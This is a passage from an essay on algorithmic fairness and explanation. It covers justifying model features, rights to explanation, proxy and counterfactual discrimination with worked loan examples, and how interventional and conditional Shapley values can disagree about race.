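People make up coherent accounts of whatever facts they have and then trust the accounts because they are coherent, a habit psychologists call the *narrative fallacy*. Requiring a story also gives firms a motive to invent one. In the social media case, the engineer could have told the court that people make friends with others like themselves, so an applicant whose friends have poor credit is probably a risk too. Selbst and Barocas note that this might have satisfied the court, even though the engineer knew it might have little to do with the real reason.

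Reviewers can partly guard against this by writing down which way they expect a feature to push the score, and why, before they learn the real direction. If they guess wrong and then find an equally good story for the real direction, they have learned that they can come up with a good story for either one.

### Whether every feature needs a story

In US employment law, a test that disadvantages a protected group must have a "manifest relationship" to the job. Selbst and Barocas point out that a whole model can have such a relationship even if none of its features does, as long as the outcome it predicts clearly matters for the job and its predictions are statistically valid. Similarly, knowing one rare word has no obvious bearing on whether someone will be a good editor, but a score on a 200-word vocabulary test might.

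People who insist on a link for each feature want a check on the model besides statistics. The asthma case shows why, because a model that predicted deaths accurately would still have sent the wrong patients home. The validity of the whole model is a reason to tolerate some odd features, but reviewers should still examine them.

Selbst and Barocas propose *documentation* as another kind of check. Developers make many decisions that people can't see by inspecting the finished model: which outcome to predict, which data to collect, which alternatives to drop, and how the organization will use the result. A lender can build a model to avoid defaults or to maximize profit. It can refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, or have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. If developers record these decisions and their reasons, other people can judge whether the reasons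 were good, even when a feature remains unexplained. In the social media case, the record of the earlier test would be a far better defence than the story about friends.

Documentation also covers what the organization does with a prediction, which inspecting the features can't reveal. Chicago's police used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. When the city applied for funding, it said it would offer these people more social services, but according to Selbst and Barocas it ended up only putting them under surveillance, a change of purpose that left the model's features the same.

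Documentation can mislead because the firm writes it, and a developer who expects a lawsuit will record respectable reasons. Selbst and Barocas would make the records available to outsiders, either by publishing them from the start or letting courts and regulators demand them, and would let litigants question the developers under oath. They accept that some models will remain hard to judge even then. They also leave open how much cost should count. For example, a lender may have known of a feature that made better sense and predicted equally well, but rejected it because it was expensive to measure.

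### What a reasonable story needs

A *reasonable story* is an account of why a feature bears on the outcome that is good enough to justify using it. None of these authors sets out a full list of what such an account must contain. The following list is a synthesis of requirements that they and others discuss separately:

1. The story is true of the model. Rudin's objection to models that imitate a black box applies here, because a good reason for using income is worthless if the model actually relies on something else.
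2. The story has support beyond the correlation it is meant to explain, and it could have turned out to be false. Grimmelmann and Westreich ask for validated evidence of the hidden link. The need for a test that the story might fail follows from Selbst and Barocas's trouble with the wolves.
3. The feature does not work only by revealing which group a person belongs to. This is Grimmelmann and Westreich's main concern, and one way to check it is to see whether the feature still predicts the outcome among members of the same group.
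4. The reason is a permissible one for this particular decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, compares this with the rules of evidence in a criminal trial, where a court must ignore some facts even though they bear on guilt. Lazar suggests that a lender should likewise ignore a person's internet browsing history, however well it predicts repayment.
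5. The story covers the choice of the outcome to predict and of the cut-off, as well as the feature. This comes from Selbst and Barocas, and it requires documentation.

The study of web browsers that Kim cites is a good test for the list. It found that employees who had installed their own browser stayed longer. The chief analytics officer of the company involved had a ready explanation, which Selbst and Barocas quote: installing a browser shows that someone is "an informed consumer" who has made "an active choice".

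An employer that wanted to use this finding would first have to show that the choice of browser does raise scores in its model, and by how much. It would then need evidence for the analytics officer's explanation. If the officer is right, people who install their own browser should also show more initiative in other ways, and the browser should predict much less once the employer has measured initiative directly. Unless the employer checks both predictions, this explanation is no better supported than the opposite one, that people who like to try new software also like to try new jobs.

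An applicant's choice of browser could easily be related to group membership. Older applicants, for example, may be more likely to keep the browser that came with the computer, in which case the model might be favouring younger ones. The employer would have to check whether the browser still predicts length of stay among applicants of similar age.

Whether the reason is permissible depends on what the browser indicates. Initiative is a reasonable thing to look for in many jobs. But some applicants may use the preinstalled browser because they apply from a computer in a public library, where they cannot install anything. A rule that marks people down for not owning a computer would be hard to defend. An employer that cares about initiative would do better to measure it directly, just as Grimmelmann and Westreich suggest that a police department should measure motivation if it finds that motivation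 explains the taste for fast songs. This would also make the model harder to cheat, since anyone who hears about the browser rule can install another browser in a few minutes.

The employer would also have to defend its choice to predict length of stay. People who stay a long time are not necessarily good at their jobs, and people may leave early because they fall ill, have a child to look after or have a bad manager. The model could give lower scores to applicants who resemble people who left for these reasons. The cut-off matters too, because a small bonus for the browser changes the result only for applicants near it.

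The published evidence consists of a correlation and a guess at the reason for it, which is not a reasonable explanation for judging applicants by their browser. If the model also put a protected group at a disadvantage, an employer could not justify it under either of the legal proposals. If it did not, the case against using the browser would be weaker, but rejected applicants could still complain that the employer had judged them on something nobody had connected to the work.

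### Who is owed a justification

Several philosophers have asked whether people affected by a decision have a right to an explanation of it, and what the explanation would have to contain. Vredenburgh (2021) defends such a right in *The Right to Explanation*. One example is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify bad teachers. Teachers lost their jobs because of their scores and could not find anyone to tell them why.

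Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to have a say in what the rules are, to plan one's life around them, and to challenge mistakes and unfair treatment. People need this ability most in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the job market. People who want to plan need to know the rules and what generally helps people to satisfy them, and those who want to challenge a decision need to know the rule and the main reasons for having it.

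The case of Kyle Behm shows why the reasons matter. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminatory and complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to make of "red". Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score can do little with that fact alone. They can object much more effectively if they know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it probably is not.

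This supports the view that a list of features is not enough, but it makes explanations more expensive. Vredenburgh limits the cost by asking only for a general description of the rules and free experts to help people use it, as caseworkers do in some welfare systems. A general description can be useful. For example, the Australian government accused people of having received too much in benefits because its algorithm treated their yearly income as if they had earned it in equal amounts every fortnight, though many had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could contest their notices without any details of their own case.

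A simplified description of a complex model may be wrong about the person who relies on it. Vredenburgh accepts some inaccuracy where an institution hands out benefits and individual decisions matter less. But where an institution imposes serious harms or decides what people are entitled to, the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

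Lazar agrees that explanations matter, but thinks that decision-makers owe them mainly to the political community. Automated systems give some people power over others. In a society of equals, Lazar argues, such power is acceptable only if the people who hold it keep within set limits and have the community's authorization. The community can enforce those limits only if it can tell whether power holders are keeping to them, so those in power must be able to explain their decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter wardens by a secret process and keeps no record of their names. A warden who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot prove that the town appointed them, and Lazar argues that such a warden has no real authority.

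For Lazar, good results are not enough, because a lender could make the right decision by luck or for a reason the community would reject, and a small change in the data might have reversed it. He wants explanations to show whether decisions are robust and rest on the right reasons. It can be enough to explain the system as a whole and be able to account for individual decisions only when asked. Lazar means this view to apply to companies too, but it fits public bodies better than private lenders, which voters have not directly authorized.

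In *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace*, Kim (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from employment law. Rights that let individual workers see or contest their data are of limited use because algorithmic discrimination is systemic, but broad oversight by regulators can make the tools more transparent. The refused car-loan applicant has the same problem as these workers, because she sees only her own case.

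In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that there is a right to explanation, but accepts that explanations would be valuable and asks what they would have to include. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and explains that the applicant lacks a long loan history. The explanation is true and shows the applicant what to change. But the bank may care about loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second reason is much less fair. An explanation that only names loan history doesn't show which reason applies, so people also need to know why it counts before they can judge the decision.

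Taylor sees three obstacles. With complex models, it may be impossible to find out reliably which features made the difference. Even where it is possible, an automated system doesn't have reasons in the sense that a person does, so asking for them makes little sense. And an organization that provided such explanations would have to open itself to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced, a burden that might be too great to support a right to them. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

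The second obstacle is less serious than it looks, because the bank's developers had reasons for including loan history, or at least for leaving it in, and documentation would record them. Taylor accepts that a system might have reasons in this indirect way, but adds that organizations usually keep them secret. A law can require organizations to disclose these reasons more easily than it can make a neural network readable.

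Focusing on outcomes has drawbacks too. An applicant who learns that a bank approves men and women at the same rate still doesn't know what to do differently next time, and Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's ability to direct their own lives. This approach would also miss faults like the asthma rule, at least until the hospital had sent patients home and some of them had died.

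### The complaint of a double standard

Loan officers, judges and managers often cannot say why they decided as they did, and the reasons they give may be ones they thought of afterwards. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue on these grounds that people who demand full transparency from algorithms apply a double standard. If a bank may employ a loan officer whose thinking nobody can inspect, it seems unfair to stop the bank from using a neural network for the same reason.

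The objection works against anyone who wants to know everything that goes on inside a model, but it has less force against a demand for justification, because institutions already require people to justify their decisions. Vredenburgh mentions due process, which requires decision-makers to justify their actions in public with suitable reasons, and UK employment law, under which employers must explain a dismissal if the employee asks. Nobody expects an employer to describe how their brain works. Vredenburgh defends a right that applies equally to a bureaucracy without computers, and concludes that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

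Günther and Kasirzadeh go further, according to Taylor, and hold that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings. Lazar's point that a single system can concentrate power in very few hands could support this view. A biased judge affects the defendants in one courtroom, but the head of the company that makes COMPAS can affect bail decisions in dozens of places at once by telling its engineers which definition of fairness to adopt.

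Grimmelmann and Westreich openly treat people and algorithms differently. Their rule requires an explanation only from employers who let a model built by an algorithm select applicants. They think an employer who designs a hiring procedure in the traditional way can simply ask its designers what it is for. This is too trusting, since the designers might say anything, like the imagined judge who always cites a lack of remorse. An employer who favours applicants from a particular university should also have evidence that those applicants do the job better.

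Medicine is the hardest case for those who demand explanations. Alex London, as Taylor reports, observes that doctors have good evidence for many treatments but cannot explain well why they work. London concludes that demanding an explanation for every automated clinical decision would be a mistake. But strong evidence for a treatment goes beyond a correlation in old records. It often comes from trials in which doctors gave the treatment to some patients and not to others, while the employer with the browser rule has run no such trial.

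## What features can and cannot reveal about discrimination

An employer who wants to defend the browser rule has to show that the browser predicts something besides an applicant's age. Reading the model will not show whether it does, because a feature that measures something useful can look the same as one that only reveals which group a person belongs to. The two can also produce the same approval ratio.

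### Two worlds, one model

Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 loan applicants. The lender's model approves anyone with "long tenure", meaning at least three years with one employer. In group A, 400 applicants (80%) have long tenure, compared with 100 (20%) in group B.

In world 1, the repayment rate depends only on job tenure. In both groups, 80% of applicants with long tenure repay, and 50% of the others do. In world 2, the rate depends only on group. Whatever their tenure, 90% of applicants in group A repay, and 40% of those in group B do. Members of group B might have less family wealth to fall back on, for instance.

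| Applicants | Repay in world 1 | Repay in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, long tenure (400) | 320 (80%) | 360 (90%) |
| Group A, shorter tenure (100) | 50 (50%) | 90 (90%) |
| Group B, long tenure (100) | 80 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| Group B, shorter tenure (400) | 200 (50%) | 160 (40%) |
| Everyone with long tenure (500) | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Everyone with shorter tenure (500) | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |

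A lender with no record of group membership sees only the last two rows. These are the same in both worlds, so the lender will learn the same rule in both. In either world, the rule approves 400 people who repay and refuses 250 who would have defaulted, so it is right about 650 of the 1,000 applicants. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the approval ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

A reviewer would probably accept the rule on the grounds that people with steady jobs have steady incomes, which is true in world 1 but false in world 2. An auditor who computes the approval ratio would object to the rule in both worlds, since 0.25 is far below the four-fifths threshold, but neither the auditor nor the reviewer can tell which world they are in.

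The lender can use the first four rows to distinguish the two worlds by comparing, within each group, the repayment rates of people who have the feature and people who don't. The difference is 30 percentage points in both groups in world 1 and zero in world 2. This *within-group check* needs repayment records and group membership for the same people.

Both are hard to get, because a lender that already uses the rule sees repayments only from the people it approved. In world 2, it would notice that 90% of its borrowers from group A repay and only 40% of those from group B, which is a strong warning. But it would not learn that the 100 people it refused in group A were just as reliable as the 400 it approved, unless it had records from before the rule or lent to some people it would refuse under the rule.

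Many US lenders guess people's groups from surnames and addresses, and errors in those guesses can make the check misleading. If the guess is wrong for a random fifth of each group, the people labelled A in world 2 include 340 with long tenure, of whom 87% repay, and 160 with shorter tenure, of whom 65% repay. Tenure seems to predict repayment within the group, but only because the lender has mislabelled some members of group B, most of whom have short tenure. A lender with poor data on race could therefore sincerely conclude that it is in world 1.

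Most real features probably lie between the two worlds, predicting a little within each group and a little more by revealing which group a person belongs to. A feature that passes the check can still be unfair. If employers dismiss members of group B more readily, tenure may predict repayment well in both groups and still bring the employers' discrimination into the lender's decisions.

### Proxies and resolving variables

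A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. In world 1, the arrows run from group to tenure and from tenure to repayment. In world 2, they run from group to both tenure and repayment, with no arrow between tenure and repayment. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use such graphs to define discrimination in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017).

A variable is *resolving* if group membership influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, for example, women had a lower admission rate than men overall because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women did slightly better than men. Someone who thinks applicants choose their departments freely can treat department choice as resolving. A model shows *unresolved discrimination* if the protected characteristic influences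 its output along any path that does not pass through a resolving variable.

They use "proxy" more narrowly than most writers, for a variable that group membership influences and that, in people's judgement, should not affect the decision. A name is a typical case. A model is free of *proxy discrimination* if changing the proxy would leave its output the same on average across the whole range of outputs, or in symbols:

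P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

R is the model's output and P is the proxy. The "do" means somebody sets the proxy to a value, as when a researcher changes the name on a résumé. This differs from comparing people who already have different names, because those people differ in other ways too.

In both worlds of the loan example, group affects tenure, and tenure decides the loan. But tenure deserves a different label in each. In world 1, tenure affects repayment, which is a reason to call it a resolving variable. That reason is missing in world 2, so tenure looks like a proxy there.

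Deleting a proxy from the model may not be enough. Suppose employers are quicker to dismiss people with names typical of group B, and that such a name costs a worker one year of tenure on average. The name then affects the loan decision through tenure even if the model never sees it. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to remove this influence when the effects are linear. The model has to subtract the proxy's effect from the other feature, which here means adding the lost year back:

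adjusted tenure = tenure + 1 × (1 if the name is typical of group B, otherwise 0)

An applicant with such a name and two years in the job would count as having three. But the model can make this correction only if it takes the name as an input, and any reviewer with a list of forbidden features would remove it. The lender also has to know how much the name itself affects tenure. It can't use the average gap in tenure between people with and without such names, because group membership may affect tenure in other ways.

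Kilbertus and colleagues assume that somebody can draw the right graph, and they prove that data alone cannot always supply it. They use two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. In one, group affects a legitimate feature, that feature affects the outcome, and the best model uses only that feature. In the other, group affects the outcome directly, and the best model adds group membership to a different feature. The statistics for group, features, outcome and score are identical in both scenarios, so no test of the data can tell the two apart, even with complete records of everyone's group. The numbers must match exactly for this to happen, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that this is not far-fetched when somebody has designed the predictor. The within-group check works for the two loan worlds, but it cannot generally replace knowing how the data came about.

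### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask about individuals. A model is *counterfactually fair* to a person if it would have made the same decision had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership influences changing accordingly. Formally, for a person with features x in group a, and for any other group a′ and output y:

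P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a)

Ŷ is the model's output and A is the protected characteristic. Both sides describe the same person, whose background traits stay fixed.

In one of their examples, removing race from an insurer's model can make its prices unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges this group, even though it never looks at race. If it also used race, a linear model could separate the preference for red linked to aggression from that linked to group membership, and the insurer could charge only for aggression. A reviewer who insisted on deleting race but accepted car colour would make the prices less fair.

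The definition is strict. If group membership affects tenure, some members of group B would have had long tenure had they been in group A, so the lender's rule is counterfactually unfair in world 1 as well as in world 2. Even a perfect forecast of default can fail it, for example if members of a group cannot repay because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that accept some pathways from group to decision. A lender using one would have to decide which pathways are acceptable, which is the same judgement as calling tenure resolving.

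The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected characteristic does not influence, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they used entrance test scores and earlier grades to predict first-year grades, with data on 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex had influenced all of these. So they assumed that a hidden trait, "knowledge", affects all the scores and is independent of race and sex. They estimated it for each student and predicted first-year grades from the estimate. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for a model without race and sex, and 0.929 for the fair model. A version of the fair model with stronger assumptions about how the scores arise had an error of 0.918.

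These figures show the loss from requiring fairness if the assumed graph is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind such a graph generally cannot be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable, and say people should treat them as provisional. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes the same weakness. Before applying the definition, people must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what would make one of them close to the real one. For example, they must decide whether a law student of another race would have had the same parents or gone to the same school.

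Researchers also disagree about whether the definition adds much to a demand for equal approval rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that it does, against a paper claiming that the two are basically the same. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) finds that earlier definitions of proxy discrimination variously depend on statistical association, causal effect or intention, and concludes that no single one is clearly right. In world 2, tenure is a proxy by the statistical standard, but not by the standard of intention if the lender honestly considered steady jobs important.

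### Gillis's simulated lender

The loan example has one feature, but real lenders may have hundreds. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that with so many features, inspecting a model's inputs no longer protects against discrimination. Gillis uses real mortgage applications from the Boston area, with more than 40 variables for each applicant, to construct a hypothetical lender. The lender trains a model on 2,000 applicants to predict default and applies it to 2,000 others. The data do not include defaults, so Gillis simulates them by modeling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to published default rates.

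The simplest policy is to delete protected characteristics from the model's inputs. Gillis tried to predict two of them from the remaining variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median age and 0.90 for marital status, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model could therefore use age without having it as an input.

A stricter policy deletes proxies too. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because the model had less information to tell applicants apart, whatever their race.

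A reviewer who checks features one by one can miss what they reveal together. Suppose half of each group rents a home and half of each group owns a car. In group A the renters are the people with cars, while in group B the renters are the people without. Neither fact alone helps predict a person's group, so the reviewer would approve both features, even though together they identify everyone's group. Real data are never this neat, but a flexible model can combine dozens of weaker clues to a person's group.

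The strictest policy allows only features approved in advance. In the simulation, this made predictions less accurate. It could also keep people out of the credit market if the approved features are the traditional ones. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had one that a standard model could not score. Gillis notes that black and Hispanic people are more likely to be in either group. Rent records might show that some people without scores are good risks.

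Gillis distinguishes two faults a feature can have. A *biased world* feature accurately records a disadvantage, such as a woman's lower income where employers discriminate. A *biased measurement* feature misrepresents the person. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, a missing degree is weaker evidence of low ability for them than for white applicants. In a small invented example, a model given each person's race could adjust for this, and the gap in predicted risk between the groups shrank. The same feature can therefore do more harm in a model that excludes race than in one that includes it, so a reviewer cannot tell from a feature's name how much harm it does.

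The results on age and marital status are stronger evidence than the racial gap in predicted risk, because they come from real applications and do not depend on the simulated defaults. The racial gap does depend on them, and because Gillis derived the defaults from lenders' rejections, it may partly reproduce those lenders' prejudices. Also, a model that could work out someone's age does not necessarily do so. Gillis accepts that recovering a characteristic matters less when it only stands in for something else, such as wealth, because with better data the model can find the wealth directly. The danger is greater when the characteristic itself affects repayment, as age may, because better data then only help the model to recover it.

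Gillis proposes that regulators run each lender's pricing rule on the same set of hypothetical borrowers. They could then check whether similar borrowers get similar prices, and whether the rule widens or narrows the price gaps that the lender's previous method produced.

### Meeting a target with hair length

A regulator who looks only at outcomes can also approve a bad model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) studied methods that use a protected characteristic during training to bring groups' approval rates closer together, but do not give it to the finished model as an input. These methods are appealing because the model seems to treat everyone alike and also produces equal results.

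Lipton and colleagues invented 2,000 job candidates and an employer who had always hired on work experience alone. The men averaged about 11 years of experience and the women about 5. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a model with one of these methods. It hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

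The hair-length example is exaggerated, but something similar happened with real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The data covered about 9,000 students, and the university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. Lipton and colleagues added artificial discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejected, then trained a model on half of the altered records. The other features revealed little about sex (an AUC of 0.59), but the method still used that information. On the remaining students it turned 43 admissions into rejections, 5 of them for women. These women apparently had interests or backgrounds more typical of male applicants.

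Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any given pair of approval rates, no such method can be more accurate than openly setting a different pass mark for each group. This is because separate pass marks let the employer take the best candidates from each group, whereas a model that has to infer people's sex will pass over some strong candidates for weaker ones who look more like the group the method is meant to help. In the admissions data, the hidden method reached an approval ratio of at most 0.776. Separate pass marks gave 0.783 at the same accuracy, and close to 1 when accuracy fell by less than one point.

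The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows each candidate's true chance of success, which nobody does, and it covers targets for approval rates but not every other standard of fairness. It also does not make separate pass marks lawful, since they explicitly treat people differently by sex. The hair example does not depend on these assumptions. The model passes the outcome test, but anyone who reads its two features can see that it is indefensible. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues more broadly that methods for shrinking a measured gap can deepen injustice if they ignore what caused the gap.

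### The price of a simple model

Making a model readable for reviewers may require simplifying it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this can hurt the disadvantaged group. They assume that an applicant's true merit depends on their features and not on their group, and that the disadvantaged group's share of applicants falls as merit rises. A *simple* rule, in their sense, uses only some of the features and gives everyone who matches on those features the same average score. Short decision trees and models with only a few selected variables work this way.

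World 1 meets these assumptions, with the chance of repayment as merit. Suppose the lender simplifies its model by dropping tenure, so that everyone gets the same score of 65%. When the model included tenure, group membership added nothing to its predictions. Without tenure, group membership helps predict repayment, because 74% of group A repay (370 of 500) and 56% of group B (280 of 500). A lender that wants accurate predictions now has a reason to lower the scores of group B members, including the 100 with long tenure. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule that ignores group membership creates this incentive.

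They also prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that selects better applicants and accepts more of the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender has money for 500 loans. If everyone has the same score, it has to choose at random, so on average 65% of borrowers repay and half of the loans go to group B. The lender could instead lend first to the 100 members of group B with long tenure and choose the other 400 borrowers at random. About 67% would then repay, and 56% of the loans would go to group B.

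But the better rule singles out members of group B, which a lender might not be allowed to do. If the lender restored tenure for everyone, 80% of borrowers would repay and only 20% of them would come from group B. The theorem shows that some complex rule beats the simple one on both measures, but that rule may not be the full model.

Removing a single feature can have the same effect. Some US cities and states forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records, to help people who have one. In a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. Employers who could no longer see applicants' records may have used race to guess who had one. A reviewer who removes a feature because it seems unfair should ask what the decision-maker will use in its place.

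The theorem applies more closely to some readable models than to others. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest sorts people into a few large classes, much as the theorem describes. The additive model for pneumonia keeps all 46 features and does not give large classes of patients one average score, so it falls outside the definition. The theorem also measures every rule against the applicants' true merit, but a hospital or lender has only records. A complex model can learn whatever is wrong with those records, as the neural networks in the pneumonia project probably did.

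### The case for reviewers with better information

Defenders of feature review can accept all of these results and still point out that each alternative relies on people judging features. No calculation can settle whether tenure is a resolving variable or a proxy, so someone has to decide. Under Gillis's proposed test, a regulator checks whether similar borrowers get similar prices, and must first say which features make two borrowers similar. The lender's rule treats similar people alike if tenure is on that list, and looks discriminatory if it is not. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents causal graphs as a way to make such assumptions explicit. Reviewers can argue more precisely about a graph than about a list of features, because a graph requires them to state what they think causes what.

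In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett and colleagues try to turn the review of inputs into a statistical procedure, the Input Accountability Test, which they base on US employment law. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each feature into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder that does not, and excludes the feature if the remainder is correlated with a protected characteristic.

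Applied to the loan example with actual repayment as the outcome, the test would exclude tenure in both worlds. Among people who repay in world 1, 86% of group A and 29% of group B have long tenure, so tenure is still associated with group after accounting for the outcome. In world 2 the figures are 80% and 20%. The test therefore excludes the feature that predicts repayment equally well in both groups, along with the one that works only by revealing group. This supports Gillis's complaint that even the traditional features used in lending would probably fail the test.

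The within-group check is less strict, and it is enough for a reviewer judging a single feature, as in the tenure rule. It would not show that renting and car ownership together indicate group membership, so someone also has to test how well all the features combined predict it, as Gillis did for age and marital status. With both results, a reviewer could reject tenure in world 2 and debate its use on the merits in world 1. At many US lenders, developers have no access to data on race, so the reviewer would have to come from the compliance team or a government agency.

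## Tests of explanations made after the fact

Reviewers have to know that a lender's model uses tenure before they can argue about whether it should. If they cannot read the model itself, they have to rely on a post-hoc explanation being faithful to it. Researchers have tested faithfulness by calculation, by running several explanation methods on the same decisions, and by simulating an organization with something to hide.

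### How the main methods work

*LIME* fits a simple model around one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the refused applicant's data, for example with a little more income or one fewer late payment, and runs them through the network. It then fits a linear formula to the results, in which the closest copies count most. The formula looks like the scorecard, and its weights are the explanation for this applicant.

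*Shapley values* share credit among features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it is revealed. That change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

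φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the credit for feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of features already revealed, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the output when only those features are known. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than half a million such sets, so software such as the popular package SHAP usually estimates the result.

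A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would flip the decision, such as "wait four months" for the car-loan applicant. A decision usually has several such explanations, because a small change can mean changing few features or changing features by small amounts.

A *surrogate model* is a readable copy of the whole black box. The developer runs many cases through the black box and trains, for example, a decision tree to reproduce its outputs. Rudin's objection applies here because the tree may reach the same outputs using different features.

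### Two honest answers about race

To compute Shapley values, one must define the model's output when only some of the features are given. A model normally needs all its inputs, so the method fills in the missing ones and averages the outputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example small enough to check by hand to show how much the Shapley values depend on the way the method fills in the missing inputs.

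Suppose a model has two features, postcode and race, each coded as 0 or 1, and its output equals the postcode value. In the town where it is used, everyone of one race lives in one postcode and everyone else lives in the other, so the two features always have the same value. Each is 1 for half the residents. For a resident with both features equal to 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between the two features.

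The *interventional* variant draws a missing feature's value from the whole town, regardless of the known feature's value. The *conditional* variant draws it from people who match the resident on the known feature.

| Features known | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Race only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

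In the interventional column, revealing race never changes the output, whether before or after postcode, so race gets 0 and postcode gets 0.5. In the conditional column, whichever feature is revealed first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

One reviewer therefore concludes that the model ignores race, and another that race counts as much as postcode, although both used a standard method correctly and in good faith. They may not know which variant they used. According to Janzing and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defined credit in the conditional way but approximated it in the interventional way because that is easier to compute.

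Janzing and colleagues think the interventional variant is right, because the question is what the model does with its inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn that the conditional variant could lead fairness reviewers to blame a model for relying on a feature it does not use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional variant still gave them credit.

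Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they prefer the interventional variant for a refused borrower. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub and set each applicant's features to the average value one by one, starting with the feature that had the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. But this result is nearly automatic, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional credit is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount.

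Chen and colleagues also see a use for the conditional variant in fairness work, because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. However, it cannot distinguish indirect from direct dependence in the town example. Suppose a second model's output equals race and ignores postcode. The conditional variant again gives 0.25 to each feature. The interventional variant distinguishes the two models, but it gives race no credit in the postcode model, even though both models make the same decision about every resident. If an output of 1 means approval, the approval ratio is 0 for both. The interventional values are the relevant evidence for a complaint of unequal treatment, but a complaint of unequal impact needs the approval ratio.

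Another weakness of the interventional variant is that it runs the model on people who do not exist, such as a resident of one postcode with the race found only in the other. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, avoid this by using only combinations that occur in the data. On the COMPAS records, their method estimates how far each defendant's race worked for or against them, even if race was not an input and the algorithm is secret. The method is therefore more like an outcome test for individuals than a description of the model's rule.

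Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two variants agree only when the features are independent of each other. A proxy is by definition not independent of the protected characteristic. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes credits for features also reports the assumptions behind them. Without those assumptions, a reviewer cannot tell what the credits measure.

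### How often methods disagree

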